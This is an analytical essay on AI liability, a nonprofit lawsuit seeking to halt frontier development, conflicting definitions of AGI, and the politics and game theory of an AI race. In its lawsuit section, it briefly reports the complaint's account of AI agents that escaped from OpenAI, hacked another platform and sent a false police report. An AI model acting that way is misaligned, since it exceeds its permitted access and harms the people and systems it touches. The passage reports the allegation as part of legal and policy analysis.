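A person who sues must usually show that the defendant probably caused the harm. Suppose 10 people with some illness would end up in hospital this year anyway, and bad advice from a company's chatbot sends another 5. If nobody can tell the two groups apart, there is only a one-in-three chance that the advice caused any given admission. Everyone who sued would lose, although the company put five people in hospital. If the advice had caused 15 extra admissions instead of 5, the chance would be 60%. All 25 patients could then win, making the company pay for 10 admissions it didn't cause.

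The evidence is often better in chatbot cases, because the conversation is saved and shows what advice the person received. But it can't show what they would have done without the advice, which is especially hard to establish after a suicide because suicides usually have several causes.

Liability also works badly when many people each lose a little. If false summaries cost ten million people three dollars each, the total is $30 million, but no one person has enough at stake to hire a lawyer. Class actions help when everyone has suffered in much the same way, and attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf. Neither helps much when people gradually lose trust in what they read, because nobody can trace that harm to one company or calculate each person's share. Several of the harms on Bender's list are of this kind, so she needs environmental rules and labour rights as well as lawsuits.

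A third difficulty is that a company can't pay out more than it has. If a firm with assets of $500 billion runs a project with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the firm's expected loss is at most $5 billion. On purely financial grounds, it would not spend $6 billion to remove the risk.

Insurance can narrow that gap, since insurers will demand precautions to protect their own money. But Anthropic warned investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. By Teachout's reasoning, that warning should have frightened investors away, but Anthropic's shares began trading nine days later. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, and they may have thought a catastrophe unlikely.

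### The suit to stop frontier development

An order to stop dangerous conduct doesn't have these problems, because it comes before the harm. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court for such an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute that lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves, and the groups say they had to divert resources from other work.

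The lawsuit follows Bender's advice by using an existing law against companies, but it doesn't follow her advice on language. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with hundreds of AI agents that "escaped" from OpenAI and hacked another platform, then describes agents that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Bender would object to nearly every verb, because they present software as the actor. Three paragraphs later, however, the plaintiffs write that "Defendants must be stopped", meaning the companies.

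The plaintiffs also rely on warnings that Bender regards as hype. They quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", along with similar remarks by Altman and Elon Musk, and say that the companies are right. If Bender is correct that the warnings are unsubstantiated, the plaintiffs lose much of their evidence of catastrophe, though they can still cite the break-ins. The companies are in an awkward position too, because their obvious defence is that their own leaders were speculating.

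No court had ruled and no company had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The practices the plaintiffs want declared unlawful include developing AGI or superintelligence. A judge who banned that would have to define AGI for the companies. The complaint describes it as AI that meets or exceeds human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains, but an engineer trying to obey the order could reasonably ask which domains count and how to measure them.

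## Whether AGI and superintelligence have definitions

A judge who wanted to ban AGI would find several published definitions, and the choice among them could decide the case. Under one, the 2023 version of ChatGPT was already an early form of AGI. Under another, AGI requires a score of 100%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57%.

### Bender's case against the terms

In June 2025 Hanna and Bender reviewed what some people in the industry mean by AGI. OpenAI defines it in one line, in terms of economically valuable work. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to define it by a profit figure. Hanna and Bender concluded that the definitions mostly suit the finances of the organisations trying to build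 AGI, or the "cultural mystique" of fringe movements.

Hanna and Bender wrote that the term AGI "lacks a precise meaning" and refers to no particular technology that is about to arrive. They did not claim that nobody had defined it. They object because the word influences policy anyway. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said people shouldn't worry about AI's climate emissions because AGI would solve the problem. Hanna and Bender also think promises of AGI helped to motivate a bill to stop American states regulating AI for ten years, which the House of Representatives had just passed.

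Bender's 2026 encyclopedia article is mainly about "AI" and mentions AGI only briefly. She traces the term "AI" to a grant proposal for a summer project in 1956, whose organisers needed one label for work on programming languages, artificial neurons and much else. People now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, match photographs of faces and produce text. She writes that these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, and that the shared name creates the illusion of one thing that can learn anything. She is right about protein predictors and face matchers, but her point fits recent LLMs less well, because developers now run the same model on mathematics problems, spreadsheets and unfamiliar games.

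Her other main argument is that most definitions of AI rely on an idea of human intelligence that is itself ill-defined, and that grew out of race science and the belief that a single number can represent a person's abilities. A definition could count a program as AI if it does something that only people could do before, or only if it can do anything people can do, but it would also have to specify what counts as something people can do.

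"General" is also ambiguous, as Bender's article helps show. In the ordinary technical sense, a system generalises if it works on data its developers held back during training, as when a spam filter catches a message that wasn't among its examples. A method can also be general because engineers can apply it to many kinds of data, even though each finished system does one job. AGI is much more ambitious, since it requires a program that learns as flexibly as people do. Bender complains that researchers have offered success on a very large or varied dataset as evidence of that flexibility.

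The complaint that AGI names no particular technology is weaker. In 1950 "malaria vaccine" named no particular substance either, but researchers knew what such a vaccine had to do, so they could have recognised a successful one. A better test is whether anyone has described what AGI must be able to do, clearly enough for two honest testers to agree on whether a system can do it.

### Six ways to draw the line

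OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones, and "most" could be measured by jobs or by wages. In an economy where 40 people work at desks for $100,000 a year and 60 do physical work for $50,000, software that outperformed all the desk workers would cover 57% of the work by wages but only 40% by jobs.

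The profit test came from an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a December 2024 news report on it in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Hanna and Bender call this "much more well-defined" than the alternatives. It is, but because the agreement referred to an ability, somebody would still have had to forecast sales and costs. The test also depends on business conditions, so a price war could push a system back below the threshold without changing any of its parameters. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object that the iPhone can also generate billions without being generally intelligent.

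In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for rating AI systems. A system at level 1, "emerging", does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. At level 2, "competent", it at least matches the median skilled adult. Levels 3 and 4 start at the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a level 5 system outperforms everyone. A chess program can reach level 5 as a narrow system. To earn a level as a general system, it must reach that level on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. The researchers rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" and used "artificial superintelligence" for a general system at level 5. They didn't fix the list of tasks, so two testers with different lists could rate the same model differently.

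Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors, who include Marcus and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, define AGI as AI that can at least match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of ability tests to find which skills tend to go together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and an AI must score all 100 to count as AGI.

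| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The totals depend heavily on weighting the ten abilities equally. If storing memories counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70, GPT-5 would score 44 and GPT-4 would score 21. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent, however many points it gets for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) contains a similar objection to averaging the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept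 that other weights could be reasonable, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. The weights don't affect which systems count as AGI, though, because a system needs full marks for all ten abilities.

The most mathematical definition is one that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a formula:

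Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

π is the agent, a rule for choosing each action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so it measures how complicated the environment is. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Σ adds up the weighted rewards across all environments in E, and the total, Υ (capital upsilon), is the agent's intelligence.

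Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in the simple one and 0.4 in the complicated one scores 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125. An agent that expects 0.4 in the simple one and 0.8 in the complicated one scores 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075, so it is less intelligent by this measure.

The formula makes the idea of intelligence exact, but no value of Υ marks the beginning of AGI, and nobody can calculate the real score. E contains infinitely many environments, and mathematicians have proved that no program can find K for every case. K also depends on the programming language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that almost any agent can score close to the maximum under a perverse choice of language.

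Most writers take their definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the word in a 2014 book for any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". This excludes a chess program, but "greatly", "virtually all" and "of interest" leave room for argument. A system slightly better than every living person at every mental task would be superintelligent on DeepMind's scale but might not be by Bostrom's definition.

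### What the Microsoft agreement says now

For almost seven years, the meaning of AGI affected who would be paid. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's work if OpenAI had reached AGI. According to Willison, the companies agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In February 2026, the companies said the definition of AGI in their contract had not changed.

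Microsoft and OpenAI replaced these terms on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep its licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, but that the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took this to mean that the clause no longer applied, and Quartz (2026) reported that Microsoft no longer had to assess whether OpenAI had reached AGI before working out what it owed.

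About four months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the GPT-6 Astra press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman had just called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Nvidia had an obvious interest in the announcement. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come.

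OpenAI and Microsoft had a precise definition of AGI while money depended on it. Once it didn't, OpenAI's president used the term freely and declined to define it precisely. This is the best evidence for the claim that people define AGI in ways that suit them. Nothing suggests that he waited for the contract to change, but under the earlier terms a formal declaration would have gone to the panel.

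The charge fits Hendrycks and colleagues less well. Their scores gave no company grounds to announce AGI, and they wrote that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Marcus was consistent with that when he replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Forrester criticises Marcus for using ten requirements from a bet instead of the definition he had helped to write. It considers several of those requirements closer to superintelligence.

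### Four verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

Astra is a good test of these definitions because its results are uneven. The Chinese writer 吴 (2026) collected several in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "When will AGI really have arrived?"). The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a difficult mathematics test, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on a test that resembles real office workflows.

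Astra's most famous result was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar environments without giving it the rules. It got that score with software that OpenAI supplied, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. With the testers' standard software, it scored 62.7%. The testers said they did not claim that Astra was AGI.

| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? |
|---|---|
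| OpenAI's charter | Probably not, though OpenAI suggests it is |
| $100 billion profit test | Not shown |
| DeepMind's levels | Yes, at level 1 or higher |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not; no published score |

OpenAI told reporters that Astra probably marks the beginning of AGI, and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connects this claim to the company's charter, which defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Astra's score of 41.4% on office workflows makes it hard to believe that it meets this standard, as does the fact that much of this work is physical. However, the score is only the share of test tasks Astra completed, and it doesn't show how Astra compares with human workers, some of whom would fail the same tasks.

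OpenAI has not earned anything like $100 billion in profit. Whether Astra could earn that much depends on prices, competitors and the cost of running the model, so even a perfect test of the software couldn't settle the question.

Astra qualifies as AGI most easily on DeepMind's scale, because anyone who accepts that ChatGPT was emerging AGI in 2023 must accept that Astra is at least that. Whether it has reached level 2 depends on which tasks the tester includes. It would easily reach that level on a list full of mathematics and programming, but might not on a list of long, messy office jobs.

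The Hendrycks definition requires full marks, so a system missing one skill fails. GPT-5 scored nothing for storing long-term memories. OpenAI's software improved Astra's ARC result by carrying earlier reasoning forward and compressing it. This looks rather like a "capability contortion", the term Hendrycks and colleagues use for a strength that makes up for a missing ability, but they would have to decide whether it counts as one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sets out a way to judge claims about AGI, notes that the definition also doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

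### The podcast's attack on the Hendrycks definition

In December 2025 Hanna and Bender spent an episode of their podcast on the Hendrycks paper. Bender objected to its first sentence, about the "gap" between AI and human cognition, because the word implies that the two lie on one scale. When she read out that 100% signifies AGI, she asked, "Percent of what?" Bender and Hanna (2023), *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, had made the same complaint about a gap in response to a magazine article by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued that AGI had already arrived.

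The overall score is a percentage of the points on a list. Hendrycks and colleagues could add that they measure ten abilities separately and warn that the total can hide a critical weakness. They write that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a form of "amnesia". But they put the totals in their summary, and people repeat those figures.

The objection about validity is more serious. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Bender argued that researchers can't give software a test designed for people and assume that the test still works. In people, a good vocabulary score is evidence of other abilities because cognitive abilities tend to go together. GPT-5 scored 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories, a combination that would be unlikely in a healthy adult, so its high score in one area may be much weaker evidence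 of its other abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They test each ability instead of inferring it from the others, recommend rewording questions in case a model has learned the answers, and treat success on a dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show that each test measures the same thing in software as in people.

Hanna and Bender also attacked the theory's origins. Hanna cited criticism of Raymond Cattell's writings on eugenics, and John Carroll's signature on a 1994 public letter about intelligence research that followed the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. They argued that ranking people by intelligence is a eugenic project even when the researchers have no such connections. The paper's authors could reply that a theory's history doesn't determine whether it is accurate, and that their scores rank programs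 rather than people. Still, using a "well-educated adult" as the standard brings a judgement about people into the definition. The paper explains that the phrase means somebody highly proficient in everything it tests, which a college degree does not guarantee.

Some of the podcast's smaller points are also good. The definition awards its point for US history for a top mark on an American school examination, and it divides history into European, US and world history as those examinations do. The paper acknowledges that its examples are in English and not culturally neutral. Bender asked whether a system made of "rocks and tides" that reasoned over geological time would fail to be AGI merely because it was slow, and under this definition it would. Excluding it on the grounds that nobody who takes a million years to answer matches an educated adult would be a choice about what to value, not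 a discovery about intelligence.

Her joke that a Python script that reverses a list must be "1% AGI" is less convincing. The script would fail nearly every other test, and the definition requires breadth to exclude such programs.

### Which charge the evidence supports

The claim that AGI has no definition is false if it means that nobody has defined the term, since Hanna and Bender themselves quote a definition. If it means that the definitions conflict, it is clearly true. The definitions classify Astra differently because they measure different things: work, profit, rank among people, or a set of mental abilities. More testing of Astra would not resolve that conflict.

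The claim that nobody can measure AGI is true of only some definitions. No one can calculate Legg and Hutter's score, and the charter's definition is too vague to apply without further choices. The DeepMind levels become measurable once somebody chooses a list of tasks. Testers can apply the Hendrycks definition now, although they may disagree about borderline answers and what the results mean. "Superintelligence" is harder to measure, since Bostrom's definition comes with no test and politicians who use the word rarely define it.

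Bender's strongest point is therefore about how people use the words. Someone who announces AGI without choosing a definition has said almost nothing that anyone could check, and many listeners can't supply one themselves. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that only about 70% of people at the largest AI conference, and about 10% of the public, seemed to know what the letters stand for. Bender's own standard, from the encyclopedia article, is that discussions of AI need working definitions "for the purposes at hand". The Hendrycks definition can meet that standard for a researcher comparing two models, even if it would be useless in a commercial contract.

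### Vague words and exact rules

Vague words can still be useful. Nobody can name the moment when a child becomes an adult, but people understand the word "adult", and legislators pick an age when they need a cutoff. "AGI" can work the same way. It lets people discuss whether AI might soon do most of what people do, and prepare for it, before they agree on a test.

Vague terms become a problem when people have to obey rules that use them. Canada's proposed AI law, for example, would have governed "high-impact systems" but left the definition to later regulations. Legal scholars criticised this, and the bill failed. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, use the case to show how poor definitions delay regulation.

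One solution is to replace the vague idea with something measurable, as Alan Turing did in 1950. As Bender recounts, he set aside the question "Can machines think?" because it would require definitions of both "machine" and "think", and asked instead whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. But a system can pass such a test without having the quality people cared about. Weizenbaum's ELIZA kept up a conversation using a few simple rules.

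The European Union's AI Act sets a computing threshold for "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. If a developer uses more than 10^25 calculations to train one, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, calculations, which is above the threshold, but the same model trained on half as much text would fall below it.

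A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that its model isn't dangerous enough to warrant these duties, and the Commission can extend them to a smaller model that is. The duties don't depend on whether anyone thinks the model is AGI, a term the Act doesn't use, so OpenAI's would be the same whether Brockman announced the AGI era or retracted the announcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that Europe has no check before release, so OpenAI doesn't need permission to launch a model there.

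The number of calculations used to train a model is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to the model's danger. As training methods improve, developers can get more ability from the same number of calculations, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold. Luccioni and LaCroix similarly call the threshold of 10^26 in a 2023 American executive order outdated almost from the start. The European Commission can change its threshold, but officials then have to keep track of what models can do, which requires some of the judgement that the number was supposed to avoid.

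### When the critics say "AI"

Luccioni and LaCroix largely agree with Bender about the word "AI" and apply the argument to the industry's opponents. Protesters carry posters showing killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Someone painted "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on a research institute in Montreal. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that people who oppose all of this as "AI" also treat it as one powerful thing with a will of its own, which is how the companies like to present it.

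They separate three problems that people often confuse. A speaker may move between a method, a product and an imagined future system without noticing. People may not agree on the criteria for AI. And the word may not refer to a single kind of technology. Each problem can occur without the others. For instance, experts could agree on strict criteria for "AI" and still find that the things that met them had little in common.

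Treating different kinds of "AI" as one thing can do harm. Huang told an interviewer that the world would use much more fossil fuel over the next few years, and that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". But the programs that help most with climate modelling and new materials are mainly small predictive ones, according to Luccioni and LaCroix, while the data centres are mostly for LLMs, which have so far shown little use for such work. A critic who rejects "AI" as a whole makes the same mistake and ends up opposing the climate models too.

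This criticism partly applies to Bender. She puts "AI" in quotation marks and asked Congress to say "automation" instead. But the section headings of her encyclopedia article include "AI is an ideology" and "AI is a way to centralize power", which a reader could easily take as claims about every program called AI. She would reply that she is describing what people do with the idea of AI, which can be a single idea even if the technologies have nothing in common.

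Luccioni and LaCroix overstate their case when they write that policy meant to govern "AI" must fail if the word names no unified class of technology. Legislators can write a definition into the law, as the EU did using a number. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves recommend narrow laws, and cite British rules on models that generate child abuse images and a Colorado law on discrimination in automated hiring. They also give no measurements to show that protest strengthens the companies, and some of their examples suggest the opposite. Opponents of "AI" used vague slogans, but they have persuaded San Francisco, New York State and Thailand to pause the construction of data centres, a restriction that is clear to builders.

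## Whether there is an AI race

Politicians who talk about an AI race often say the goal is AGI or superintelligence. People define those terms in conflicting ways, so it isn't clear where such a race would end, and Bender doubts that it leads to anything worthwhile.

### What Bender has said

Bender made her clearest remark on the subject in *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a KQED podcast episode from autumn 2025. People often ask whether she worries that students will get left behind, and she often answers, "where is everybody going?" She said the phrase "left behind" suggests that other people are running off into a brilliant future, and she doesn't see one. She thinks companies have oversold the technology, and she also wouldn't want a future of interacting with screens instead of people.

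In the same interview she argued that AI "boosters" and "doomers" both treat AI as one thing that is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about whether it will solve everyone's problems or kill everyone. Talk of a race rests on much the same assumption, because few people would race towards something they thought might never exist. Hanna linked hype to rivalry, saying it works through fear of missing out, such as a manager's fear that competitors will leave the firm "in the dust".

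Bender has said less about China. In April 2025 she and Hanna devoted a podcast episode, *AGI: "Imminent", "Inevitable", and Inane*, to AI 2027, a scenario in which an American company and a Chinese one compete to automate AI research. AI 2027 compared its exercise to the US military's planning for a conflict over Taiwan, and Bender remarked that Sinophobia (hostility towards China and its people) would run throughout it. She later complained about footnotes suggesting that the scenario's spies might be acting under coercion, which she took as an attempt to hide the prejudice. Hanna, not Bender, picked out the line about a "twin arms race" against China and American rivals, and also said that OpenAI had turned to the China story because it was the most reliable one.

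Prejudice in a story about China is a good reason to distrust the story, but American and Chinese organisations may still be competing. The argument that there is no race because there is no finish line is mostly an inference. It extends the remark about students to companies and countries, and adds Bender's comment to Gulan that "AI" isn't one thing. If it isn't, people building different kinds of AI may not be working toward the same goal.

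### What a race requires

An ordinary race needs a shared finish line, competitors who know about each other, and a prize for coming first. The race to the Moon had all three. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man there and bringing him home safely before the decade ended. The race ended in 1969, when anyone could tell that the Americans had done it.

AI development has no agreed finish line. OpenAI's president has already announced the "AGI era", but neither OpenAI nor its rivals have stopped. Definitions of AGI conflict, so one company can say it has reached AGI while another denies it. Nobody can say which company is ahead, except on a particular test.

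An undefined goal also means there is no agreed moment to stop. A government that suspended a safety rule "until we win" the race to superintelligence could keep it suspended for as long as it liked, whereas people would know when to demand the rule back if winning meant landing on the Moon.

The other two conditions are easier to meet, at least for companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google know a lot about each other's products, though DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, surprised many people with a strong model in January 2025. The prize for being first is harder to judge. Google was not the first search engine, but it came to dominate the business. Some customers already use services that send each request to whichever model suits it, so a company that leads by a few weeks may gain only a few weeks of extra sales.

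The best case for a large prize is that a lead might grow. If one company is six months ahead and both improve at the same speed, the lead stays at six months. But if the leader's models let it do research 50% faster than its rival, after a year its lead will be 12 months of progress at the rival's pace, and it will keep growing. Copying shrinks the lead, since a rival can study a finished product, hire staff who built it, or read about the methods. The size of the prize depends on which effect is stronger, and that may change as AI does more of the research.

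Whether countries are racing is more complicated. In 2017 the Chinese government said it wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so the ambition to lead is real. But rivals can badly misjudge each other. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was well ahead. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, Graylin says one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries is that China wouldn't slow down if America did. His claim is hard to test unless America slows down.

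It is also unclear what a country would win. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead, Bauschard (2026) asks which abilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slight advantage in AI models would become military domination when factories, energy, minerals and allies still matter. History lends his doubts some support. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still became a rival superpower. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain what the leader would do with its head start.

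### How governments use the idea

AI companies helped bring the idea of an AI race to Washington. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the next day to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement linked to a letter with a five-point plan. DeepSeek's model caused a stir later that month. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, write that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

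The White House published its AI Action Plan, subtitled *Winning the Race*, that July. At the launch, Trump said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it, as USSC's *America's AI Action Plan unpacked* (2025) recounts. In the plan's introduction, officials wrote that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Having the largest ecosystem is a more definite goal than reaching AGI, since people can count data centres and customers. But it is a position in a ranking, which can change from year to year.

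The plan recommended removing regulations, building data centres faster and withholding federal AI money from states with "burdensome" AI rules. It also recommended research into understanding and controlling AI systems, and government testing of advanced models for security risks. The plan evidently treated racing as compatible with some safety work.

The idea of an AI race also came up in the debate over the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking China’s Global AI Governance Plan*, the host, Justin Hendrix, said that many supporters of the moratorium seemed to want to "throw off the shackles" so that America would beat China. The Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

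Trump raised the idea at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. He said that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", partly because "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, credits the last quotation to Fox News and warns that news outlets transcribed parts of the speech differently. According to Reuters' *Trump at UN* (2026), Trump also said that America was leading China "by a lot", that he would not "stifle growth", and that law enforcement agencies would rein in the industry if necessary.

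The sentence about winning is nearly a tautology, because Trump didn't say what counts as winning super intelligence or what the winner gets. But he used it to support a definite policy of rejecting what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. The leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures. Neither the United States nor China had signed that appeal, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that the leaders who spoke after Trump kept saying "artificial intelligence" rather than use his new name.

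In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that talk of AGI makes the present course of AI seem inevitable, because if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. It said this gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. It added that the argument is hard to contest because AGI has no clear definition or timescale. This position is close to Bender's, and the institute cites her among the scholars who dispute the basis for claims about AGI, but the argument about government inaction is the institute's own.

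When asked on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, Trump replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports the exchange, citing Reuters.

The AI Now Institute itself points out that fear of China led to increasingly aggressive export controls, and the order that took Fable 5 offline was also an export control, so "inaction" isn't quite the right word. Race framing seems to discourage rules that protect people from American companies more than it discourages rules that keep technology from foreigners, and export controls would do nothing for someone who lost a job because of a chatbot.

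The institute also cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because officials feared that Japan would dominate AI. The institute calls the initiative a failure even on its own terms. Japan's big computing project of the time also missed its most ambitious goals.

### A model of a dangerous race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models what could happen if the race were real. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

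The winner's AI is safe with probability s. If it isn't safe, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway (n is the number of teams). In return it is slightly more likely to win. The extra chance of winning is proportional to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. These effects balance when

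s = μ / (n × e)

or at s = 1, if the formula gives more than that. When μ is 1, the results are as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster likelier. A larger μ makes it less likely, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

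Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leading team has to worry that the one just behind could overtake it by dropping precautions. The leader therefore sets its safety level no higher than its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The average lead between two such teams is one-third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%, compared with 50% when the teams know nothing about capabilities.

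A leader with a lead of 0.9, however, would choose a safety level of 0.9. So if Trump is right that America leads China by a lot, then under this model he has more reason to take precautions than he would if the lead were narrow.

The model assumes a finish line, which real AI development lacks. In the model, one team wins by building a single decisive AI, a disaster hurts everyone equally, and each team chooses its precautions only once. Bender rejects the idea that such an AI is coming, and Hanna mocked AI 2027 for reducing politics to "a game theory exercise". Armstrong and his co-authors usefully showed what follows from their assumptions, but such calculations can't show that the assumptions are true.

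### Two firms deciding whether to rush

An invented example with two firms, A and B, shows how much depends on the prize. Each firm can either be careful or rush. The table gives A's payoff in each case, and B's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| What happens | A's payoff if being first wins a lot | A's payoff if being first wins little |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 | 3 |
| Only A rushes | 4 | 2 |
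| Only B rushes | 0 | 2 |
| Both rush | 1 | 1 |

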